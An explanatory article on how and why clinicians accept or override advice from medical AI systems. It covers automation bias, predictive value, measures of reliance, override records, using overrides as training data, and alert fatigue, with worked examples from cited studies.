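# Why clinicians accept or override medical AI recommendations

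## What counts as accepting or overriding medical AI advice

Medical AI systems advise clinicians about individual patients. They mark suspicious areas on scans, raise alarms, score risks and suggest diagnoses or treatments, and in most settings a clinician decides whether to act on the advice. For example, emergency doctors commonly order head CT scans to look for bleeding inside the skull, and in a growing number of hospitals software analyses the images alongside the radiologist. The software may mark a spot as probable bleeding, but the radiologist may examine it and see no blood.

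*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) describes this arrangement in a US network whose radiologists read scans remotely. An overlay on the image shows where the software detected bleeding, and the radiologist remains responsible for the final reading. If she disagrees with the software, that alone does not show which of them is right. Calcium deposits, patient movement and streaks in the image can all trigger a false flag, but radiologists also miss bleeds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, in which the software detected a few real bleeds that two radiologists had both missed.

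A clinician overrides a recommendation when she sees it and then acts against it or dismisses it, as when software flags a possible bleed on a scan and the radiologist reports the scan as clear. She accepts a recommendation when she acts as it says. Both terms describe what she does, regardless of what she believes. A radiologist who had already spotted the bleed accepts the flag by reporting it, and so does one who still sees no bleed but reports a possible one because she fears a lawsuit. A radiologist who signs her report before the software's result arrives has not overridden anything, because she never saw the recommendation. Some of the radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed complained of such delays.

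### Forms of advice

The usual umbrella term is clinical decision support (CDS), meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, with or without machine learning. Usage varies, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) cites a list that includes computerised alerts, documentation templates and reference material. This section distinguishes six forms of advice because clinicians override each differently.

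An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system with the typical design for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. When the doctor enters a prescription, a warning appears that describes the general problem and then gives the details. The doctor must either remove the medicine or override the alert by giving a reason for prescribing it anyway. Overriding here is a discrete act that the computer can record along with the reason.

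Some alerts are passive, meaning they require no response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied drug warnings at a Seoul hospital that appear as a line of text in the order screen. A doctor overrides such a warning by continuing with the order, and the system collects no reason. Park and colleagues also had to infer some overrides, because doctors sometimes deleted an order after a warning and then entered the same one again. The researchers counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

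A radiologist overrides an image flag by contradicting it in her report, even if the overlay stays on the screen. Leaving a scan unmarked is also a form of advice, because it implies that the software found nothing. A radiologist who reports a bleed on an unmarked scan therefore overrides the software just as much as one who dismisses a flag.

It is harder to say what counts as overriding a risk score, because a score doesn't recommend an action. A sepsis score might put a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 12% over the next few hours. A clinician can glance at that number and move on without leaving any trace. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an emergency physician who said of one sepsis score that "most of us ignore it". Clinicians clearly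 override a score only when the hospital has tied it to an action. For instance, if nurses must call a doctor whenever the score passes 10%, a nurse who doesn't call has overridden it.

Treatment suggestions do name an action, but it often has several parts. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested such a system with intensive care clinicians. The underlying model, the AI Clinician, sorts a sepsis patient's condition into one of 750 states and picks one of 25 treatments for the next few hours, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A doctor can give the vasopressor and withhold the fluid, or give both later than the model suggests. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "negotiation" and describe three other patterns: some clinicians ignored the advice throughout,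 some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and some adopted at least part of every recommendation. Recording only whether clinicians accepted the advice would misdescribe those who negotiated.

Answers from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are even harder to classify as accepted or overridden because one answer can contain several suggestions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a tool used in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. When the clinician clicks a button, the model processes the notes in the patient's record and returns possible diagnoses, further tests and management steps. The clinician may order one of the tests and disregard everything else. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 randomised trial, therefore sorted clinicians' responses into full, partial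 and no adherence. Separately from adherence, an expert panel judged whether each decision was clinically justified.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, object to describing users as either accepting or rejecting an AI's verdict. AI information may prompt a doctor to look for a contradiction in the chart or weigh another plan, and this may make it useful even if nobody adopts the recommendation. The objection is convincing for complex treatment decisions, but less so for a prescription, which the doctor either signs or does not, or for the flagged CT scan, where somebody still has to decide whether the patient needs treatment for a bleed.

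### The four outcomes

A clinician can accept or override advice that is either correct or incorrect, which gives four combinations. Accepting incorrect advice and overriding correct advice are mistakes, while the other two combinations can prevent a mistake.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct advice followed: the radiologist reports a real bleed that the software flagged. | Correct advice rejected: she dismisses the flag, and the bleed goes untreated. |
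| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: she reports a bleed where there is only calcium, and the patient undergoes needless tests or treatment. | Wrong advice rejected: she recognises the calcium and reports no bleed. |

"Correct" here means right for the particular patient, which is a stricter test than factual accuracy. The difference matters most for drug alerts. A warning that a dose exceeds the usual limit may be accurate, but the patient may have taken that dose before without harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, lists prior tolerance among the reasons reviewers accept for overriding a dose alert. An override is appropriate if it was right for the patient, judged by the outcome, a reference diagnosis or expert review.

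A second expert or a later scan can usually confirm whether a patient had a brain bleed. But there is often no way to confirm which fluid treatment was right for a patient with sepsis, because the patient receives only one course of treatment, nobody observes how the other would have gone, and specialists disagree about which is best. In such cases, it is hard to tell the top and bottom rows of the table apart, or to establish that a particular override was an error.

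An override rate counts overrides of correct advice and overrides of wrong advice together. If a hospital's clinicians accept every recommendation, its override rate is zero, but they have followed all of the system's wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes "appropriate trust" as the aim for research, meaning that clinicians should accept recommendations only when the AI warrants it.

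### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. Lyell and colleagues adopt a definition in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the person uses the alert as a shortcut and stops checking. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of this tendency and to "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

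The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe medicine because of a false warning. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a radiologist skims a scan that the software left unmarked and so overlooks a small bleed. Omission errors are easy to leave out of a count because there was no alert to accept or dismiss. If the absence of an alarm counts as advice, they belong in the table with cases of wrong advice followed.

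A clinician can give the same wrong answer as the software without automation bias. The radiologist, for example, might have mistaken the calcium for blood without any help. To distinguish such mistakes from automation bias, researchers need to know how clinicians decide without the advice, so Lyell and colleagues had participants prescribe in some scenarios with no alerts. Automation bias can also occur when people do check the advice. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

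Under-reliance is the opposite fault, in which a clinician rejects correct advice that would have improved the decision. Rejecting sound advice does not count as under-reliance if the clinician's own plan was just as good. Under-reliance tends to cause less alarm than automation bias, perhaps because a doctor who trusts her own judgment appears to be doing her job. It can still harm patients, for example when a clinician dismisses a correct AI finding and misses a bleed.

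### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

How often a clinician should override the system depends on how often it is wrong, which three measures describe. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct.

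Suppose 50 out of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. The software flags 45 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also wrongly flags 19 of the 950 scans without a bleed, so its specificity is 98%. Of the 64 flags the radiologists see, 45 are correct, so the PPV is about 70%. The 936 unflagged scans include 5 real bleeds, which radiologists could miss by relying on the software, making omission errors.

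At a hospital where only 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, the same software flags 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 scans. The PPV falls to 31%. Del Gaizo and colleagues call this an "accuracy paradox" because a detector with excellent test figures can seem mostly wrong to its users when the condition is rare.

The arithmetic also shows why no single override rate is right for every hospital. A radiologist who judged every flag perfectly would override about 30% of them in the first hospital and 69% in the second. Sensitivity and specificity describe the software across all patients, but a clinician looking at a flag needs the PPV, which is the probability that the flag is right.

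### From drug rules to language models

Research on overriding began with drug alerts, which follow explicit rules, such as showing a warning if the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviews about twenty years of this research, and in every count it cites, clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts. Machine learning then produced systems that learn patterns from data, such as the bleed detector and the sepsis score, and researchers began to ask when people should rely on them. Most recently, they have also studied language models.

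Jackson and colleagues argue that studies of drug alerts cannot settle the questions about newer AI systems, chiefly because those systems are more complex and more opaque. A doctor can read a drug-interaction rule and immediately see why it does not apply to her patient, but a neural network's mark on a scan gives her no such rule to check, so she has to base an override on her own reading of the image or her past experience with the software.

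The newer systems also differ from one another. Parsons and colleagues limited their review to tools that analyse tables of patient data, excluding imaging and language software because they assumed clinicians reason differently with each type. With language models, one concern is that fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Some lessons from studies of drug warnings probably apply to the newer systems. A radiologist who dismisses repeated false alerts for bleeding is in much the same position as a doctor who dismisses drug warnings, even if the software differs. That similarity is a reason to look for the same behaviour in radiology, but the drug studies cannot replace evidence from radiology itself.

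A clinician's response to AI advice depends only partly on whether the advice is right. It also depends on how many alerts she has already seen that day and how confident she is in her own judgement. It matters whether the advice comes with an explanation or a confidence score, whether she sees it before or after forming a view, and whether overriding it takes one click or a written justification. Her training with the tool, the risk of being sued and the way her employer pays her also affect her response. Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK examine some of these influences before a product goes on sale.

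## How override is measured

Researchers need a measure they can compare between groups or over time to tell whether any of these influences changes what clinicians do. Several measures are called "override rate", and the same clinicians can rank differently depending on which one is used. In an experiment, researchers can ask for the clinician's own answer before showing her the advice. Hospital records rarely contain that first answer, so studies of systems in daily use must infer overrides from clicks, orders and notes.

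### Override rate, switch rate and weight of advice

The simplest measure counts every recommendation:

> Raw override rate = recommendations overridden ÷ recommendations shown

A low raw rate may only mean that clinicians already agreed with most of the advice, as a radiologist does when she has spotted the bleed before seeing the flag. Researchers therefore often use what psychologists call a judge-advisor design, in which the participant gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. This lets them restrict the count to cases where the participant and the AI first disagreed:

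> Override rate among disagreements = recommendations overridden after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements

> Switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

The override rate and the switch rate add up to 100% if choosing an answer that is neither the clinician's original one nor the AI's counts as an override. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human reliance on AI, eight of which used the switch rate. They point out that this rate does not show whether the AI was right.

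Some advice is a number, such as a patient's risk of cancer, and a clinician can move part of the way towards it. For this, researchers use the weight of advice:

> Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a GP puts a patient's risk at 10%, an algorithm says 20%, and the GP revises her estimate to 14%. She has moved 4 of the 10 points, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A value of 0 means she ignored the algorithm and 1 means she adopted its figure. (Readers who look the formula up should know that the appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints it upside down, which would give 2.5 here.)

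Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used this measure in a vignette study, an experiment with written, hypothetical cases. British GPs estimated the risk of bowel cancer before and after seeing the output of a real risk calculator. On average, they gave their own judgement and the algorithm about equal weight. Psychologists often read a value below 0.5 as a sign that people discount advice too heavily, on the assumption that the adviser is no better or worse than the person advised, as with a randomly chosen colleague. Equal weighting is best in that case, but a GP should give more weight to an algorithm that is much more accurate than she is.

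Responses can also vary widely around an average weight. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon. They gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice 0.31. The standard deviation for the algorithm was 0.36, nearly as large as the average, so clinicians must have nearly ignored the advice in some responses and adopted it almost completely in others.

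Asking clinicians how much they trust a system can't replace any of these measures, because their answers may not match how much they follow its advice. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians rated their trust in the computer models at a median of 4 out of 10, but their ratings of patients for intensive care moved 34% of the way towards the models' advice.

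### The two appropriate-reliance ratios

None of the measures so far distinguishes good advice from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that do:

> Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

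> Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

A low first ratio means people under-rely on the AI, and a low second ratio means they give up correct answers for wrong advice. The ideal is 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will reach this, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

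Each ratio is easy to maximise on its own. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never accepts it scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised AI reliance and lowered self-reliance, so a researcher who computed only one ratio would have seen a clear improvement or a clear deterioration, depending on which.

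If people switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the two ratios add up to 100%, so only a higher total shows that they can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation scored 30% on AI reliance and 72% on self-reliance. The total is only about 101%, because they switched in 30% of the cases where the AI would have corrected them and in 28% of the cases where it misled them. They seem simply to have been reluctant to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as evidence that they could recognise wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar point formally, arguing that researchers should measure how often a person follows the AI separately from how well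 she distinguishes one situation from another.

Both ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI began with the same answer. This is reasonable because if a radiologist saw a bleed and the software also flagged it, nobody can tell which she relied on when she reported it. But it means the ratios miss false reassurance, where a clinician doubts a wrong answer until the AI agrees with it.

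An older convention does count it as over-reliance when a person keeps a wrong answer that matches the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using this convention, ten using the approach of Schemmer and colleagues and two using a third scheme, so rates of "over-reliance" from different papers may not be comparable. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people.

### An example from ear medicine

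*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. In this reader study, three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents at a Seoul hospital classified 100 eardrum images as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later they classified the same images in a new order, this time with the AI's diagnosis but no confidence score or explanation. Two experienced specialists had agreed on the correct answer for every image.

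The 13 readers made 1,300 assessments. In 499 of them, the reader's original diagnosis differed from the AI's. Readers then accepted the AI's answer in 395 cases and rejected it in 104. Those 104 rejections are 8% of all assessments but 21% of the disagreements.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Initial disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
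| AI's answer rejected | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Rejections as a share of all assessments | 8.7% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Rejections as a share of disagreements | 34.2% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 20.8% |

The choice of denominator even changes which group overrides most. Junior residents rejected the AI's answer in the largest share of all assessments, because they disagreed with it so often. Professors disagreed less often, but were the most likely to keep their own answer when they did.

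When readers accepted the AI's answer, 379 of their 395 final diagnoses were correct, compared with only 33 of 104 when they rejected it. Across all assessments, 384 diagnoses were wrong without the AI and right with it, while 46 went from right to wrong.

The tables show that at most 13 of the 46 new errors can have come from following wrong AI advice. In the other 33, the reader's original diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but the reader changed it. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation in how a person reads the same image three months apart. Some of the 384 corrections probably also reflect variation or learning over the three months, but the study had no group that reread the images without AI, so it is unclear how many.

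These 33 cases are also overrides by the usual definition, because the readers saw the AI's diagnosis and recorded a different one. The count of 104 leaves them out because there was no initial disagreement. Including them brings the raw override total to at least 137, or 10.5% of all assessments.

Yi and colleagues do not report the two reliance ratios, but their tables allow a close estimate. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images. In 443 to 448 assessments, readers started with the wrong answer and the AI had the right one. They switched in 379 of these, so relative AI reliance was about 85%. In only 41 to 46 assessments, readers started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. They kept their answer in 28 to 33 of these, so relative self-reliance was between 68% and 72%. These figures are ranges because the tables do not show how five of the corrections came about. The two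 ratios add up to well over 100%, which means that these readers, unlike the people judging hotel reviews, were much more likely to switch when the AI was right.

The readers still rejected too much advice, since the AI's diagnosis was correct in at least 64 of the 104 cases where they rejected it. Their final accuracy was 90.1%, up from 64.1% without AI, but the AI alone scored 95%, so on these images they would have done better by accepting every recommendation, with an override rate of zero. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which was not the case here.

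That doesn't justify a policy of accepting every AI recommendation. The researchers discarded any image on which the two specialists disagreed, which probably removed hard cases and inflated the AI's measured accuracy. The self-reliance figure also rests on fewer than 50 assessments, all from the five images that the AI got wrong.

### What hospital records capture

Click logs are the easiest records to collect, but they show only which button the clinician pressed, and a clinician who clicks "acknowledge" may then do nothing. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, published in July 2026, therefore counted a response to an alert only if the clinician did something more, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Acknowledging, deferring and dismissing all counted as no response. This stricter measure still misclassifies some cases. Opening a set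 of suggested orders counted as a response, even if the doctor closed it without ordering anything. A doctor who dismissed the alert to order the same test from another screen would be counted as not responding.

Many systems prompt clinicians to give a reason for an override. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined over four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Of these, 38% had no recorded reason, and for another 43% the prescriber had picked "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Of the 13,461 reasons that staff typed in, 68% were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

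Even a sensible reason for an override can be hard to interpret. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the two most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust dose as recommended", which together accounted for 61% of 496 overrides. These doctors went ahead with the prescription but said they would take the precaution the alert advised. That looks more like partial acceptance, though the recorded reason does not show whether they took the precaution.

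Researchers can check later orders instead of relying on what the clinician says. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, used a rule for each type of alert. A dose warning counted as overridden if the doctor left the dose unchanged, and an interaction warning if she ordered both drugs. A doctor and a nurse reviewed samples of the records to check whether the rules had classified the alerts correctly. Orders don't show why a clinician acted, however. If a doctor lowers a dose because a new blood test shows failing kidneys, the rule counts the warning as accepted, although she may never have read it.

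Researchers can also measure the time between an alert and the next relevant action, such as the minutes from a sepsis alert to the first dose of antibiotics. A short delay suggests that the alert prompted the treatment, unless the doctor had already decided to give it. A warning dismissed within a second may have gone unread, or the doctor may have recognized it from seeing it many times before. In the ear study, timing was almost useless as a guide. The median time per image was three seconds with and without AI, yet about a third of the diagnoses changed from wrong to right or the reverse.

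Only chart review assesses whether an override was appropriate. Reviewers read the patient's record and judge whether the clinician had good reason to override the alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate because the drug combination raised the patient's risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure. The reviewers were judging risk, so the figure does not mean that 158 patients were harmed.

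Chart review is slow, and reviewers can only consider what somebody wrote down. If a patient told her doctor that she had stopped taking one of the two drugs, the override would be reasonable, but a reviewer would not know unless the doctor had recorded it. A review of overrides alone also misses wrong advice that clinicians accepted. Park and colleagues avoided part of this problem by judging the alert and the doctor's response separately, so accepting a mistaken warning could also count as an error.

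Each method counts different things, so published override rates need to be compared carefully. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96%. Some of that variation may come from differences in how overrides were counted.

### Overrides as training data

Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude think researchers have misread these figures by treating every override as a failure. They propose using overrides to train the AI. Language model developers already do something similar when they ask people to choose between two answers and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else also expresses a preference, based on expert knowledge and a real patient's case. Later records may show how the patient fared.

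The paper's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of being hospitalised for the condition. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started this drug on his own, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of the system's suggestions. Counting these as two acceptances and one override would be misleading, because only the first clinician assessed the advice on its merits.

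If 35 out of 50 clinicians override the recommendation for lack of experience, a simple learning system will conclude that the drug is a poor choice and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers her own action a′ to the recommendation r is

> P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

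Here R is the value of an action for this patient, κ is the clinician's skill in the relevant area on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ converts any number into a probability. A larger β means that the choice is stronger evidence of which action is better. β₀ and β₁ set how steeply β rises with skill, so whether 15 skilled clinicians outweigh 35 inexperienced ones depends on these two numbers.

The proposal also sorts overrides into five types: the clinician knew something the system did not, disagreed with the recommendation on its merits, lacked the time or staff to follow it, was barred from following it by a local protocol, or lacked the skill to carry it out. Only the second type would directly teach the system what good treatment is. Sorting overrides this way is a sensible answer to the worry that many of them reflect haste, but nobody records the type, so the system has to infer it from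 patterns of behaviour. The Saudi reason codes suggest that asking clinicians would not help much.

Cost and habit are harder to filter out. The value R depends on how the clinic earns its money as well as on the patient's health, so where a referral brings in more revenue, the model can learn that referring is the better action. The system also gives more weight to overrides by experienced clinicians, so if they share an outdated practice, it learns that practice faster. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call it "amplification bias".

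The system's measure of skill is also circular, because it rates clinicians by how well its current view of good treatment predicts their choices. An excellent doctor who often disagrees with the system for reasons missing from the record could look unskilled and lose influence. Singh and colleagues would guard against this by comparing the trained model with patients' outcomes, but those comparisons are difficult too, since patients whose doctors override the advice may be sicker from the start. The framework is still a design, though the company says it is testing it and will report the results separately. The case for studying overrides is strong, but if they are used for training without being sorted first, the system would learn its users' constraints along with their knowledge.

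Singh and colleagues describe another failure that would look like success, in which the system stops making a correct recommendation. The override rate falls because clinicians can no longer override that recommendation.

### Why a lower override rate proves little

The override rate can fall because the advice improves, because clinicians defer to it more, or because the definition of an override changes. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello et al., 2025) reports one of the largest falls, from 87.64% to 33.29%, but no clinician in the study accepted or overrode any recommendation. The paper still presents the fall as evidence that confidence scores and transparency can make clinicians more willing to accept AI diagnoses.

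The researchers took 6,689 past cases of heart and circulatory disease from a database of hospital patients and had a language model diagnose each one. A formula then scored each diagnosis on the model's stated confidence, the diagnosis's similarity to the one in the patient's chart, and the length of the text. If the score fell below a threshold, the study recorded an override. The weights of these three factors and the threshold depended on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation was. The earlier figure of 87.64% came from previous versions of this procedure, before the team adjusted its parameters and refined the model.

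The study also reports that "overrides" were rare when the model was confident and nearly universal when it was not. Confidence is part of the score used to define an override, so this result largely follows from the definition. It is not evidence of how a doctor would respond to a confidence score.

A high score also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. For cases in the most transparent category, confidence counts for 0.5 of the score, similarity for 0.3 and length for 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis with the highest confidence score, a suitable length and a similarity of only 0.1 to the diagnosis in the chart would pass with a score of 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73. The procedure would record an acceptance even though the model had probably named the wrong disease. A hospital could not use the formula on a new patient, because it needs the charted diagnosis to calculate the similarity.

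Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, report another acceptance figure that involves no clinicians, and they state this clearly. They ran 480,000 simulations of psychologists reviewing an AI's mental health assessments and found that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. The simulated psychologists follow programmed probabilities, and one rule turns an override into an acceptance when its probability falls below a set level. Such a simulation can test an interface before real users try it, but the rise in acceptance depends on the researchers' own rules.

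A hospital can lower its override rate simply by showing fewer alerts. Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, offer a better way to judge such changes. They compared 19 weeks before an alert was redesigned with 19 weeks after, and checked both how clinicians responded to the alert and whether they completed the task it was meant to prompt. If a hospital suppresses its least certain bleed alerts, for instance, its radiologists will have fewer false flags to override, but the hospital also needs to count the bleeds that the software no longer flags and the radiologists then miss.

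## Alert volume, false alarms and alert fatigue

Hospitals often want to show fewer alerts because, as in the brain-bleed example, most alerts about a rare condition can be false. The problem is worse when the software is less specific. Suppose a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 20 of them have.

| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not | Total |
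|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are correct, so the PPV is 14%. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would override the other 98, an override rate of 86%.

Higher sensitivity would barely raise the PPV. Even if the system caught all 20 cases, the PPV would be only 17%, because the false alerts come from the 980 patients without the condition. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% instead would halve the false alerts to 49 and raise the PPV to 25%.

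The false alerts take up the clinician's time and may also change how she treats the 16 true ones. Alert fatigue means that clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that are false, repeated or unimportant. She would show fatigue if she dismissed true alerts that she would have acted on had she seen fewer false ones. A high override rate is not evidence of fatigue, since the clinician in this example overrides 86% of alerts while paying perfect attention.

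### Overload and desensitisation

The two main explanations of alert fatigue are overload and desensitisation. In the first, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they cannot pick out the useful alerts. In the second, they get used to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. The remedy for overload is fewer useless alerts or simpler work, while the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

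*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both accounts on three and a half years of records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians, mostly family doctors, received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

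Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders, so the amount of work did not seem to matter. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, which would take a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders down to 14%. Ancker and colleagues also looked at repeats, which they defined as alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug warnings were repeats. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats.

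If clinicians became desensitised to alerts, they would accept a new alert less and less often over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance fell this way for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. That decline more likely happened because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The evidence favours overload, but not decisively. The test of whether clinicians grow numb to repeated reminders covered only six new ones, and these clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have been numb from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The overload result comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who received more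 reminders per visit may have had patients whom the reminders suited less well. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what overload predicts. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, explains this.

Clinicians may also override a repeated alert because their reason for overriding the first one still applies, rather than from fatigue. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder about a patient, they overrode later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. If a patient has refused a vaccine, for example, the doctor has good reason to dismiss the reminder at every visit.

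Some clinicians ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of the alerts in the hospital's records system that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This clinician would look the same as an exhausted one in a click log, and ignoring a true alert is just as dangerous for the patient in either case. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors reported mainly negative effects. Some teams switched the alarms off or avoided them because earlier experience had worn out the nurses.

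### Evidence from drug warnings

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies and is the source of the 46% to 96% range given earlier for overrides of medication alerts. A 2006 review, which Ancker and colleagues cite, gave a range of 49% to 96%, so little seems to have changed between the two reviews. The newer review also collected expert judgements of whether the overrides were appropriate.

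| Type of warning | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges are too wide for an average to mean much. In one intensive care study, expert reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate, while reviewers elsewhere approved nearly all. The spread more likely reflects differences in the warnings, the patients and the criteria than careless reviewing, because reviewers agreed closely within each study that checked. Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides led to more drug-related harm, and all five found that they did.

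Doctors override so many warnings partly because few of them matter. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 warnings at their Seoul hospital and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the proportion of all warnings that are relevant is probably higher. But a doctor who judged these 382 perfectly would still have overridden 93% of them.

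*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that, in two hospitals, the system produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and staff overrode 95% of all alerts. Reviewers there most often found fault with overrides of allergy alerts, whereas the systematic review found that overrides of this type were mostly sound. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another hospital's list of alerts to switch off.

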